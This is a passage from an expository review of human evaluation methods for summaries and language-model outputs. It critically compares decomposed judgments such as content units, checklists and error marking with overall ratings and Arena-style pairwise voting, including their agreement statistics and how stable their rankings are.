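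Suppose five workers judge a summary against the first 16 units, and seven units get at least three yes votes. For the other 16 units, the filter removes one of the five workers, which leaves four votes on each. Five of these units get three or four yes votes, and three are tied two to two. Ties count as absent, so the summary contains 7 + 5 = 12 of the 32 units and scores 0.375. If ties had counted as present, it would have scored 15/32, or 0.47. Majority voting also scores a unit with three yes votes out of five the same as a unit with five. Shapira and colleagues tried to keep this information by averaging the answers instead, but the results were significantly worse.

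They then compared the crowd's scores with the experts' Pyramid scores for the same systems. Experts had also rated responsiveness at DUC, so the same comparison was possible for overall ratings.

| Correlation with expert Pyramid scores | Crowd's small judgments | Experts' responsiveness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 data, scores | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 2006 data, ranks | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 2005 data, scores | 0.81 | 0.81 |
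| 2005 data, ranks | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Shapira and colleagues gave more weight to 2006, for which they used all 20 topics instead of ten. The 2006 systems also differed more, with Pyramid scores that fell into eight significantly different groups, compared with two in 2005. But there were only 22 systems in 2006, so both correlations are uncertain. The rough 95% intervals are 0.46 to 0.89 for the crowd's scores and 0.24 to 0.82 for the experts' ratings. The crowd method tied with expert ratings in 2005 and led by an uncertain amount in 2006, so it did at least as well by this standard.

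However, the standard used for comparison favours the crowd method. Experts also build Pyramid scores from small judgments, and they used the same reference summaries from which the workers copied their statements. The crowd method is a cheaper version of theirs, so its scores should resemble the experts' scores. Responsiveness assessors, by contrast, could also give credit for useful information that no reference contained. The correlations are therefore good evidence that crowd workers can stand in for Pyramid experts, but they can't show that small judgments measure quality better than overall ratings do. In one respect the comparison put the crowd method at a disadvantage, because the overall ratings came from experts. Shapira and colleagues expected overall ratings by crowd workers to do worse than the experts' ratings. When they reran part of their own study, the crowd method's scores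 changed less than those in an earlier crowdsourced test of responsiveness.

Judging the 2006 systems cost about $108 per system, and cheaper versions were less accurate. Using three workers per unit instead of five lowered the correlations by about 0.08 on the 2006 data and 0.06 on the 2005 data. The correlations rose with the number of units per topic until about 32. On some difficult topics, even 32 units left out important information, so systems that included it scored lower than they deserved.

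In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news articles with only one reference summary each. They therefore couldn't judge a fact's importance by how many references repeat it, so every unit counts the same. They wrote the units themselves, 10.5 per reference on average, because they wanted complete lists and thought the task too complex for crowd workers.

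For one of their articles, about a football match, the reference yielded 13 units. Crowd workers found seven of them in a summary by BART, a language model, which gives a score of 0.54. The summary says that Bayern Munich beat Porto 6–1, that Thomas Muller became the competition's top German scorer and that the players celebrated with their supporters, but not whether Bayern went through to the next round. The workers nevertheless marked "Bayern Munich progressed in the competition" as present and "Bayern Munich reached semi-finals" as absent. Asking whether a reader can infer a particular fact is narrower than asking whether a summary is good, but it still leaves room for interpretation. The score also depends on how the story is divided into units. Beating Porto, the score, the competition and the day are four separate units, so a single sentence about the result can add four points out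 of 13.

Alpha for these judgments was 0.66, but Bhandari and colleagues calculated it after removing the workers who had disagreed most often with the majority on each article. This removed 23% of the annotations and produced some of the agreement. Alpha was lower for summaries made by copying sentences from the article (0.57) than for summaries in new wording (0.72), although copied sentences ought to be easier to check.

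### Ratings and small judgments from one pool of workers

An alpha of 0.66 is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for overall ratings. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of judgment from the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers. Under their Atomic Content Unit (ACU) protocol, workers judge whether a summary contains a single elementary fact, stated with only as much context as the reader needs to understand it. The researchers concede that it may be impossible to define an elementary fact precisely. In practice, they wrote one unit for the main clause of each sentence in the reference and further units for the rest of the sentence's content. This took two to five minutes per summary and about 150 hours in total.

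Workers who had passed a qualification test then marked each unit as present or absent, with the reference summary on screen for context. Three workers judged each summary in the three test collections. The basic score is the share of units present. Because adding text to a summary can never lower this score, Liu and colleagues also calculated a version that penalizes summaries longer than the reference. On CNN/DailyMail, the penalty lowers the score of a summary 40% longer than its reference by about 18%.

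For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, workers from the same pool also gave three different ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | Saw the article | Saw the reference | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each content unit as present or absent | no | yes | 0.76 |
| Rate how good the summary seems | no | no | 0.35 |
| Rate how well it captures the article's key points | yes | no | 0.22 |
| Rate how similar its content is to the reference's | no | yes | 0.27 |

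The rating for similarity to the reference is the fairest comparison with the content units. In both tasks the workers compared a summary with a reference and didn't see the article, so neither the material nor the choice of workers easily explains the gap between 0.27 and 0.76. For the other two ratings, the workers saw different material than they did for the content units and also answered a different kind of question.

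Two differences remain even in the fairest comparison. Liu and colleagues report the 0.76 for the whole collection, which includes two other datasets, and the 0.27 for the 100 articles. The workers who marked units also had help, because the researchers had already done most of the work of interpreting the reference, choosing the parts that matter and weighing the differences. Workers who rated similarity had to do all of this themselves. Supporters would answer that this help is the purpose of the method, but it means that the 0.76 measures agreement among people following one group's reading of each reference. In an early test, Liu and colleagues had several people write units for the same references, and the workers then agreed about as much whoever had written them.

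Agreement on the single yes-or-no answers was almost the same as agreement on the summary scores, with an alpha of 0.75, so the answers were consistent even before anyone added them up.

The units and the workers' judgments of them can still be odd. One reference in the collection describes a collision in which David Ospina, Arsenal's goalkeeper, hit a Chelsea player called Oscar. The researchers wrote one unit in which Ospina "clashed" with Oscar and another in which he "clattered" him, so the collision counts twice. A summary by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, mentions a match against Arsenal and a collision with "the opposing goalkeeper", but never names Ospina. The workers gave the summary credit for the fact that Ospina plays for Arsenal, but not for the fact that he is a goalkeeper.

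Higher agreement also didn't always make it easier to tell systems apart. Liu and colleagues estimated each task's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between two systems. Content units had more power than the similarity rating, but the two ratings that workers gave without a reference had more power than either, despite their low alphas. Those two ratings measure something different from overlap with a reference, so their power doesn't make them better measures of content. Still, the task with the highest alpha may not be the one that requires the fewest texts to show which system is better.

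*QAPyramid* (2024), a later variant, tries to make the units depend less on who writes them. Annotators wrote question-and-answer pairs for every predicate (an action or event) in a reference summary, producing about 17 pairs per CNN/DailyMail reference, compared with 11 atomic content units. Judges then check whether a system's summary contains each pair. Two people who checked the questions agreed in 90.7% of cases, which *QAPyramid* treats as a sign that the procedure is reproducible. But in 89.7% of cases, both had called the question valid. If the two percentages describe the same questions, ordinary kappa is only about 0.13, although Randolph's kappa is about 0.81. The checkers may well have been careful, but with so few bad questions, we can't tell whether they would have agreed about which ones were bad.

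### Long summaries and user requests

Judges have to check a summary's statements against the source to see whether any are made up, because content units from a reference can't show this. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of checking for summaries of 150 words or more. They surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, and only 44 had people judge the summaries. In 37 of the 44, judges assessed the whole summary at once, and in six they judged smaller pieces. Only 12 reported any measure of agreement between judges, so researchers had little basis for choosing between the two methods.

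Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 summaries. Some summarized the plots of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and others summarized biomedical articles from PubMed. For the small judgments, they split each summary at punctuation marks and conjunctions, and three freelancers with relevant experience said whether each piece was faithful to the source. The score was the share of pieces judged faithful. For the overall ratings, three judges scored the faithfulness of the whole summary. The table gives the average standard deviation of the three judges' scores for the same summary, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

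| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Judgments of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Most of the average difference comes from SQuALITY, where the comparison is weakest. Krishna and colleagues took the overall ratings for SQuALITY from the earlier study that introduced the dataset. Those ratings used a scale from 1 to 100 and came from different people from those who made the small judgments. The raters had also helped create the dataset. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment themselves, using a five-point scale for the overall ratings. On PubMed alone, the average spread falls from about 11.8 points to 8.3, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

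The gain also depends on how many pieces the judges check. When each judge checked a random half of the pieces, the ranking of the summaries still closely matched the ranking from checking every piece, with a Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89, but the spread between judges rose by 30 to 40%. On PubMed, when judges checked 30% of the pieces or fewer, their scores varied more than the whole-summary ratings did. The gain may therefore be smaller for short texts. A one-sentence news summary may contain only two or three pieces, and Krishna and colleagues didn't expect their results to matter much for summaries that short.

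Both methods ranked the systems in the same order on SQuALITY and on the PubMed summaries without long copied phrases, with the human-written summaries first. The small judgments gave narrower confidence intervals for each system's average, so a laboratory using them could have been more confident in the ranking. The study covers only faithfulness, and Krishna and colleagues caution that results might differ for coherence and the choice of content.

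For their checklists, which are based on users' requests, Qin and colleagues wrote 2,250 yes-or-no questions about 500 requests. One request asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, such as whether each review is one sentence long. A single review with two sentences makes the answer no. A model's score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions:

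score = Σ r / Σ m

Here r is 1 for each requirement the model met and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of requirements in each request. The sums run over the whole set, so a request with eight requirements has four times the influence of a request with two.

Three experts in language processing tested the method on 50 of the requests, with answers from five models. They first scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a scale that described every point, and then answered the checklist questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of scores to compare the models in pairs, recording which model did better on each request or whether the two tied. They then calculated how well the three experts agreed on these outcomes.

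| Fleiss's kappa | Easy requests (25) | Hard requests (25) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Checklist | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

Converting both methods to the same three outcomes was a good choice, because a 1-to-5 score and a share of yes answers aren't directly comparable. The same experts also judged the same answers by both methods, which makes this a closer comparison than LONGEVAL's on SQuALITY. The design's weakness is that the experts always gave the overall score first. This kept the checklist from influencing the score, but it also meant that they had already read and thought about every answer when they reached the checklist, and a second reading might have raised agreement under any method. The study could have measured this effect by having half the experts work in the opposite order.

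The difference in kappa was larger on the easy requests than on the hard ones. This is surprising if checklists help by breaking up complicated tasks, since the hard requests have about six requirements each and the easy ones fewer than three. Some of the questions for the easy requests are also vague, and a yes-or-no format doesn't make them clearer. One asks whether a questionnaire would be helpful to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues point out how hard it is to agree on what "helpful" means.

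The checklist also did not close the gap between crowd workers and experts. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered the same questions for each task, and their majority vote matched the experts' majority on 84% of the questions. When Qin and colleagues added up the answers to compare the models on each request, the workers' result matched the experts' in only 52% of the comparisons. In 14% of them, the workers' answers favored the model that the experts' answers placed second. Two models often differ by a single requirement on a given request, so one wrong answer can create a tie or change the winner.

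### Human comparisons since 2024

Shah, Xu and colleagues applied both methods to the notes that therapists write after a session. For *TN-Eval* (2025), they worked with five therapists to list what each section of a note should contain. Nine other licensed therapists then evaluated notes on 50 conversations. Each conversation had one note by a therapist and one by each of two language models, and two of the nine evaluators judged each note.

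The evaluators judged completeness by marking which items on the list a note covered, conciseness by marking each sentence as relevant to an item or unnecessary, and faithfulness by checking each sentence against the transcript. They also rated each quality from 1 to 5.

| Alpha | Small judgments | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.18 |

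These results are useful because the judges were trained professionals, so careless crowd work can't explain the low agreement on ratings. Part of the gap arises because average ratings for conciseness and faithfulness were between 4.3 and 4.9, and alpha tends to be low when nearly every text gets a top score. But completeness had the lowest alpha of all, even though its average ratings were only between 2.9 and 4.0. Two therapists' completeness ratings of the same note typically differed by about 1.6 points.

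The alphas for small judgments may also be inflated, because Shah and colleagues calculated them from the individual marks. Some items, such as the client's main complaint, probably appear in almost every note, while others are rare. Two evaluators who usually mark the common items as present and the rare ones as absent will get a respectable alpha even if they disagree about which notes are more complete.

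Unlike the two methods in LONGEVAL, these two sometimes ranked the notes differently. On the 1-to-5 scale, the therapists' notes came last for faithfulness, with 4.43 against 4.68 and 4.90 for the two models. When evaluators checked each sentence, they found no errors in 87% of the sentences in the therapists' notes, compared with 69% and 72% for the models. Shah and colleagues take this as an advantage of the small judgments. This is plausible because an evaluator checking each sentence has to look for a passage in the transcript that supports it, whereas someone giving a single rating can rely on an impression. However, there was no independent count of the errors to confirm it.

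Health researchers have used the approach on a larger scale. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Mallinar and colleagues (2026) split graded health rubrics into yes-or-no criteria, kept only those relevant to each question, and found that raters agreed significantly more. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 such criteria, all written by physicians.

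*LMUnit* (2024), which is mainly about training a language model to answer narrow questions, also reports that human judges agree much more when they work from explicit criteria. But if the criteria leave out something important, judges may agree more because they have all stopped considering it. Choosing good questions is also a practical problem, since *LMUnit*'s own model predicted people's preferences better with one general set of questions than with questions written for each request.

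## The case for overall judgments in large numbers

People voting between two answers can weigh whatever matters to them, including things nobody would have thought to put on a checklist. The jumbled bridge summary that earns full marks on a checklist, for example, would lose nearly every vote against a readable one. Supporters of overall judgments see this as the main advantage of the method. People choose a chatbot or a summarizer because they like its answers as a whole, so a study that asks for an overall preference measures what users act on.

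Overall judgments also need less preparation, since a voter can compare two poems without a reference answer or a checklist. Content units take many hours to write and work only for the references they came from. Many prompts for a language model, such as requests for a poem or for advice about a quarrel, have no reference answer, and two people would probably write quite different checklists for them.

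Supporters accept that single votes are noisy, but they expect independent errors to cancel in the averages, and public leaderboards collect millions of votes.

### From votes to a ranking

With two systems, it's enough to count the votes. A leaderboard may have hundreds of systems, and many pairs rarely or never meet, so a simple share of wins would favour a system that happened to face weak opponents. Most leaderboards instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a single score, θᵢ, and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

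P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one system's score and measures the others relative to it.

Suppose three systems have met 60 times in each pairing.

| Pair | Votes | Share for the first system |
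|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 to 20 | 67% |
| B against C | 36 to 24 | 60% |
| A against C | 45 to 15 | 75% |

If C's score is set to 0, B's score is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41, because B won 1.5 times as many votes as C. A won three times as many votes as C, so its score is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The difference between A and B is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, and A did win twice as many votes as B. The three scores therefore reproduce all the results exactly. If A and C had never met, the other two pairings would have produced the same scores, which imply that A would beat C 75% of the time. A leaderboard can use this method to rank systems that have never faced each other.

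Now suppose C had beaten A by 36 to 24. The votes would form a cycle, like the circular choices of one of Gillick and Liu's workers, and no set of scores could reproduce them. When every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks systems by total wins, which are now 64 for A, 60 for C and 56 for B. C ranks above B, with a predicted win rate of 52% against it, although voters preferred B by 36 to 24.

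### The main public leaderboard

The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for one answer or calls a tie. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

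Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and counts a tie as half a win for each model. It shows the results on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the three-system example without the cycle, A would be 191 points above C, and B would be 70 points above C.

For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the rankings, gives these scores and margins of error:

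| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

On these scores, voters would prefer the leader to the second model only about 51% of the time and to the tenth only about 54% of the time. To measure a 51% preference with a margin of error of one percentage point, Arena would need nearly 10,000 votes between the top two models alone.

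More votes make the scores more precise. On Arena's text leaderboard in late October 2026, without style adjustment, a model with 823 votes had a margin of error of 21 points, and one with 152,393 votes had a margin of 2. But the board listed more than 300 models, many with almost the same score, so Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could occupy given the margins of error. The model in 54th place had 79,130 votes and a margin of only 3 points, but its rank spread ran from 44th to 74th. Only 13 points separated the models in those two places, so someone choosing a model may not mind the uncertainty, but a claim that one model has overtaken another needs more care.

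Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 arena votes, notes that the same request almost never goes to more than one pair of models. Usually only one person judges a given pair of answers, so nobody can calculate a kappa or an alpha from these votes in the usual way. The leaderboard can have precise averages even though we don't know how much its voters agree.

### Overall ratings compared with facets and checklists

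We can't tell from Arena's votes whether a decomposed score would have produced the same ranking. In *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on machine-written abstracts of scientific papers. Two annotators with expertise in bioinformatics and computer science compared each abstract with the real one, rating background and conclusion on a three-point scale and method and result on a four-point scale. The researchers combined these ratings into a weighted sum and compared it with scores that people gave directly to the whole abstract.

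The direct and decomposed scores put the systems in the same order, as the two methods in LONGEVAL mostly did. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the decomposed scores varied less. The middle half of them covered a range of 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the direct scores. A supporter of overall ratings could reply that the direct scores led to the same conclusion and only needed more data. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, about 2.4 times as many direct ratings would reduce their range to 0.26.

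The matching order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scores were not independent. One annotator gave every abstract an overall score, and Chen and colleagues chose the facet weights (0.1 for background and 0.3 for each of the others) to reproduce those scores as closely as possible. The facets were also rated on graded scales, not with yes-or-no questions. Reported agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.91, but each facet's kappa is higher than its raw agreement, which ranged from 69 to 85%. That is impossible for ordinary kappa, so the researchers probably used a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

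Medical educators have compared the two kinds of score for much longer. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies in which examiners assessed doctors or trainees on simulated tasks such as surgery and resuscitation. Every study used both a checklist of specific actions and a global rating scale for the quality of the performance.

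| Pooled result | Global rating scales | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Reliability between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed with each other about as well on global ratings as on checklists, and the difference of 0.03 is well within the margins of error. Reliability between stations measures whether the same trainees do well on different tasks. Global ratings did better on this measure, perhaps because they reflect a general skill that carries over from one task to the next, while each checklist covers the steps of a single task. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76.

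These figures contradict the idea that overall ratings are always much less reliable than scores built from many small judgments. But the examiners generally had clinical training, unlike most crowd workers, and many global rating scales in medicine contain several graded items, such as how smoothly a surgeon works. Such scales are closer to separate ratings for fluency and relevance than to a single overall rating of a summary. In many studies the same person probably gave both scores, which would make them more similar.

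### Does the noise cancel?

Averaging can't remove a preference that the voters share. Researchers can look for shared preferences by giving the same answers to two kinds of judge. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, did this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison.

The crowd workers agreed with each other, and so did the experts, on 2,885 comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and on another 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in the smaller MT-Bench dataset, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons but agreed on the order of its six models.

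Ordinary noise could account for every reversal, so the 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers want different things. If all four judges had the same taste and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, then, ignoring ties, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of cases. The real judges were probably noisier than this, because the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of all comparisons.

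The models' win rates are better evidence that the experts and the crowd differ in a way that more votes would not remove. When Jha replaced the experts' judgments with the crowd's, the models' win rates shifted by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce shifts of about 1 point in a dataset this size, so most of the variation probably comes from this difference between the groups.

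### How likely is a longer ranking to change?

The six models may have kept their order only because they were far enough apart. Jha estimated what would happen in a longer ranking, in four steps:

1. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. This difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.
2. The win rates of the six models covered about 20 percentage points from best to worst. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart.
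3. If the shifts follow a bell curve, two neighbours with a 2.2-point gap have about a 20% chance of swapping.
4. Ten models make nine neighbouring pairs. If the pairs are independent, the chance that all nine keep their order is 0.801⁹, or about 0.14. The chance of at least one change is therefore 0.86.

For twenty models, the same calculation gives 0.9997. These are the probabilities of any change in the order, even a swap between the bottom two. With ten models, we'd expect about two of the nine neighbouring pairs to swap, while models far apart would almost always stay in order.

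The estimate assumes that the shifts are independent from one model to the next, that they follow a bell curve, and that six models are enough to measure their size. It also assumes even spacing. Jha supports the estimate with a check on the six-model ranking, where the formula gives a 28.1% chance of a change and resampling the real comparisons gives 28.2%.

This match is probably a coincidence. The formula gives 28.1% for six evenly spaced models, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and with those it gives about 62%. By Jha's own estimate, the pair with the 0.8-point gap alone had a 38% chance of swapping, which is higher than the 28.1% for the whole ranking. The two methods also measure different things, since resampling keeps the same two groups of judges and varies the comparisons, while the formula draws a new shift for every model. The 0.86 figure is therefore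 only a rough guide.

Jha's general point still applies to Arena, whose leading models are much closer together. In November, the top ten spanned 26 points, with an average gap between neighboring models of about 3 points, or roughly 0.4 percentage points in win rate. A typical shift of 1.9 percentage points would move a model by about 13 Arena points. This is more than any margin of error in the November table, because those margins cover only chance variation in which votes came in, not the effect of different kinds of people voting.

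Voters are known to favor long or heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, added an adjustment for this called style control. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for the differences between the two answers in length and number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The fitted model estimates how often each system would win if both answers had the same style. The adjustment corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it treats a preference for longer answers as a bias even when the extra length was useful.

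Many voters also won't notice factual errors. Arena has introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference, in effect adding a narrower judgment to the overall one.

### Removing a handful of votes

Even with the same voters, the top place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result.

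| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | people | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

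One version of GPT-4 led Chatbot Arena, just ahead of an older version. Removing just two votes, which the older version had lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place, put it first. Upsets have a large effect because a loss lowers a model's score in proportion to the chance of winning that the formula had predicted. A loss to a much weaker model can therefore count for almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

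The result is less damaging to voting than it sounds. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, so the finding mainly shows that their order meant little. The same thing happens outside text evaluation, as when removing 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team.

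Margins of error only partly solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that treat models as tied when their margins overlap. On some leaderboards, the sole leader lost that status after they removed a small share of the votes.

They suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged it and its 80 questions were carefully designed. But MT-Bench also has only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead. They found that a ranking's stability depends on the gaps between scores, and their comparison can't separate the effect of those gaps from the effect of the judges' quality.

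### Disagreement as a difference between people

People who argue that noise cancels out are treating disagreement between judges as error. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) reject this view in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* and cite Gillick and Liu's paper as an example of it. They think judges often disagree because of social differences, which researchers should study instead of averaging away.

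Mechanical Turk workers in the United States chose between two short summaries of Wikipedia biographies. One came from TextRank, a simple method from 2004, and the other from MatchSum, a 2020 system that scores much higher on the usual automatic measures. Both systems copy sentences from the original.

| Raters | Preferred TextRank | Preferred MatchSum |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% |
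| Women 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% |
| Men 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% |

Black raters under 30 also leaned towards TextRank, by 49.0% to 43.1%. Pooling all the votes would have given MatchSum a clear win and hidden the differences between these groups.

Jørgensen and Søgaard report that both groups significantly preferred TextRank, but the percentages support a weaker claim. If age and gender were unrelated among the raters, women under 30 gave about 300 of the roughly 2,000 votes. That is enough votes to suggest that they differed from other raters, but a lead of 2.7 percentage points among 300 votes could easily be chance. The researchers also compared many groups, some very small, so they were likely to find a few unusual ones.

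Their explanation for the difference is plausible. TextRank included the first sentence of the biography in more than half its summaries, twice as often as MatchSum, and that sentence usually says who the person is. Gillick and Liu's workers likewise gave their highest scores to a baseline that copied opening sentences. Those workers may have seemed to judge poorly partly because they preferred summaries that begin by introducing their subject.

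If users really want different things, a single ranking can serve some of them badly however many votes it includes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six imaginary models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, tastes are much more mixed, with ten equal groups that each have a different order. For every pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet.

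The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result for both populations, ranking the models from a to f. If each user then tries the top three, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population find only the three models they like least. Collecting more votes on pairs would not reveal this problem, because the percentages are already exact.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking rule that protects large minorities. For every k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all k models in it. In the divided population, ranking a, b and c as the top three breaks this rule, because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and 40% is more than a third. Their methods come close to satisfying the rule by asking each user to compare several chosen pairs.

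They also built a simulation from Arena data, with 20 leading models and 20 groups of users based on categories of request. The ordinary ranking broke the rule for the top four and the top five when users within each group had very similar tastes, only for the top five when their tastes varied moderately, and not at all when they varied widely. The researchers' own methods satisfied the rule every time. The simulation suggests that a popular leaderboard could overlook large groups, but not that Arena does, because the researchers had to choose how similar the users in each group were. Their methods also can't be applied to votes that Arena has already collected, because the methods must select which models each user compares.

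Researchers could find out how much disagreement comes from taste by showing the same people the same pairs again after a few weeks. Someone with a real preference should make the same choice, while someone who was guessing or not paying attention will often change it. Jørgensen and Søgaard report no such test, and Haghtalab and colleagues assume in their model that every user is consistent.

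## The case that study design matters more

Some researchers think that how a study is organized matters more than whether judges give overall verdicts or many small judgments. By organization they mean who the judges are, which texts each of them sees, and how many texts they cover in total. They expect a poorly organized study to give a different result when repeated, whatever its judges are asked. A well-organized study can produce a stable ranking even if its judges often disagree.

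The obvious test of reliability is to repeat the same evaluation with new judges, but researchers seldom do this. The most direct comparison between overall ratings and scores built from many small judgments is also much weaker than it looks.

### The rerun by Shapira and colleagues

Shapira and colleagues repeated part of their crowdsourced study of content units. They picked eight of the 22 systems from 2006 at random and had workers judge the summaries again. The systems' scores changed by 10% on average. Shapira and colleagues compared this with a 24% change for crowdsourced responsiveness, a figure they credited to Gillick and Liu and said also came from eight random systems in the 2006 data.

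Gillick and Liu's paper contains no such result. They took summaries from TAC 2009 by eight systems, chosen to span the range of expert scores, and collected one set of crowd ratings to compare with the experts' scores. Without a second set, they could not measure a change between runs. The nearest figure in the paper is the average gap of 2.4 points between two workers who rated the same summary on a 10-point scale. Shapira and colleagues may have turned this into 24%, but that is a guess. If they did, they compared the change in a system's average over 20 topics with the gap between two people's ratings of one summary, and that gap would normally be much larger than the change in an average.

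The 10% still measures how well the crowd's small judgments repeat, but workers judged the same content units both times, so it leaves out any variation from writing or sampling the units again. Shapira and colleagues don't say whether the eight systems kept their order. A percentage change also depends on where the scale starts. A move from 3.0 to 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a 10% change, but it becomes 15% if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 4, because the move is then from 2.0 to 2.3.

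Subject to that caution, the average ratings in Karpinska and colleagues' three runs differed by only about 4% between days, though those runs used a different task and each average combined 600 ratings. The rerun is therefore not evidence that small judgments are more repeatable than overall ratings.

### Error marking by professional translators

Riley and colleagues studied repeatability on a much larger scale, using translations from the 2022 WMT evaluation. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time under MQM, which converts the marks into a decomposed score. Each segment, usually a sentence, gets a score, and a system's score is the average of its segment scores.

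The data cover 181 English documents, each with 15 German and 13 Chinese translations, including one human translation in each language. Seven translators marked the German translations and six marked the Chinese, and the same three people marked every translation of a given document. Together they scored nearly 140,000 segments.

Even when translators marked individual errors, they often disagreed about which system had translated a document better. Riley and colleagues ranked the systems on each document by each translator's scores, then calculated Kendall's tau between every two translators who had marked it. The average was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Ignoring ties, two translators put about 70% of the pairs of systems in the same order for German and 65% for Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Riley and colleagues think the main cause is that some translators are harsher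 than others and mark an error as major when others would mark it as minor. Under the common formula, that difference alone changes the score by four points.

Ranking the systems over all the documents that two translators had both marked raised tau to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Crowd ratings show the same contrast between single texts and averages, so using small judgments doesn't remove it. The Chinese figure is probably higher partly because it is based on more text. Each pair of translators into Chinese had about 90 documents in common, while each pair into German had between 25 and 52, with each document cut to its first ten segments.

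To compare study designs, Riley and colleagues used the stable ranking probability. For n runs of the same design, it is

SRP = (number of ordered pairs of runs that succeed) / (n × (n − 1))

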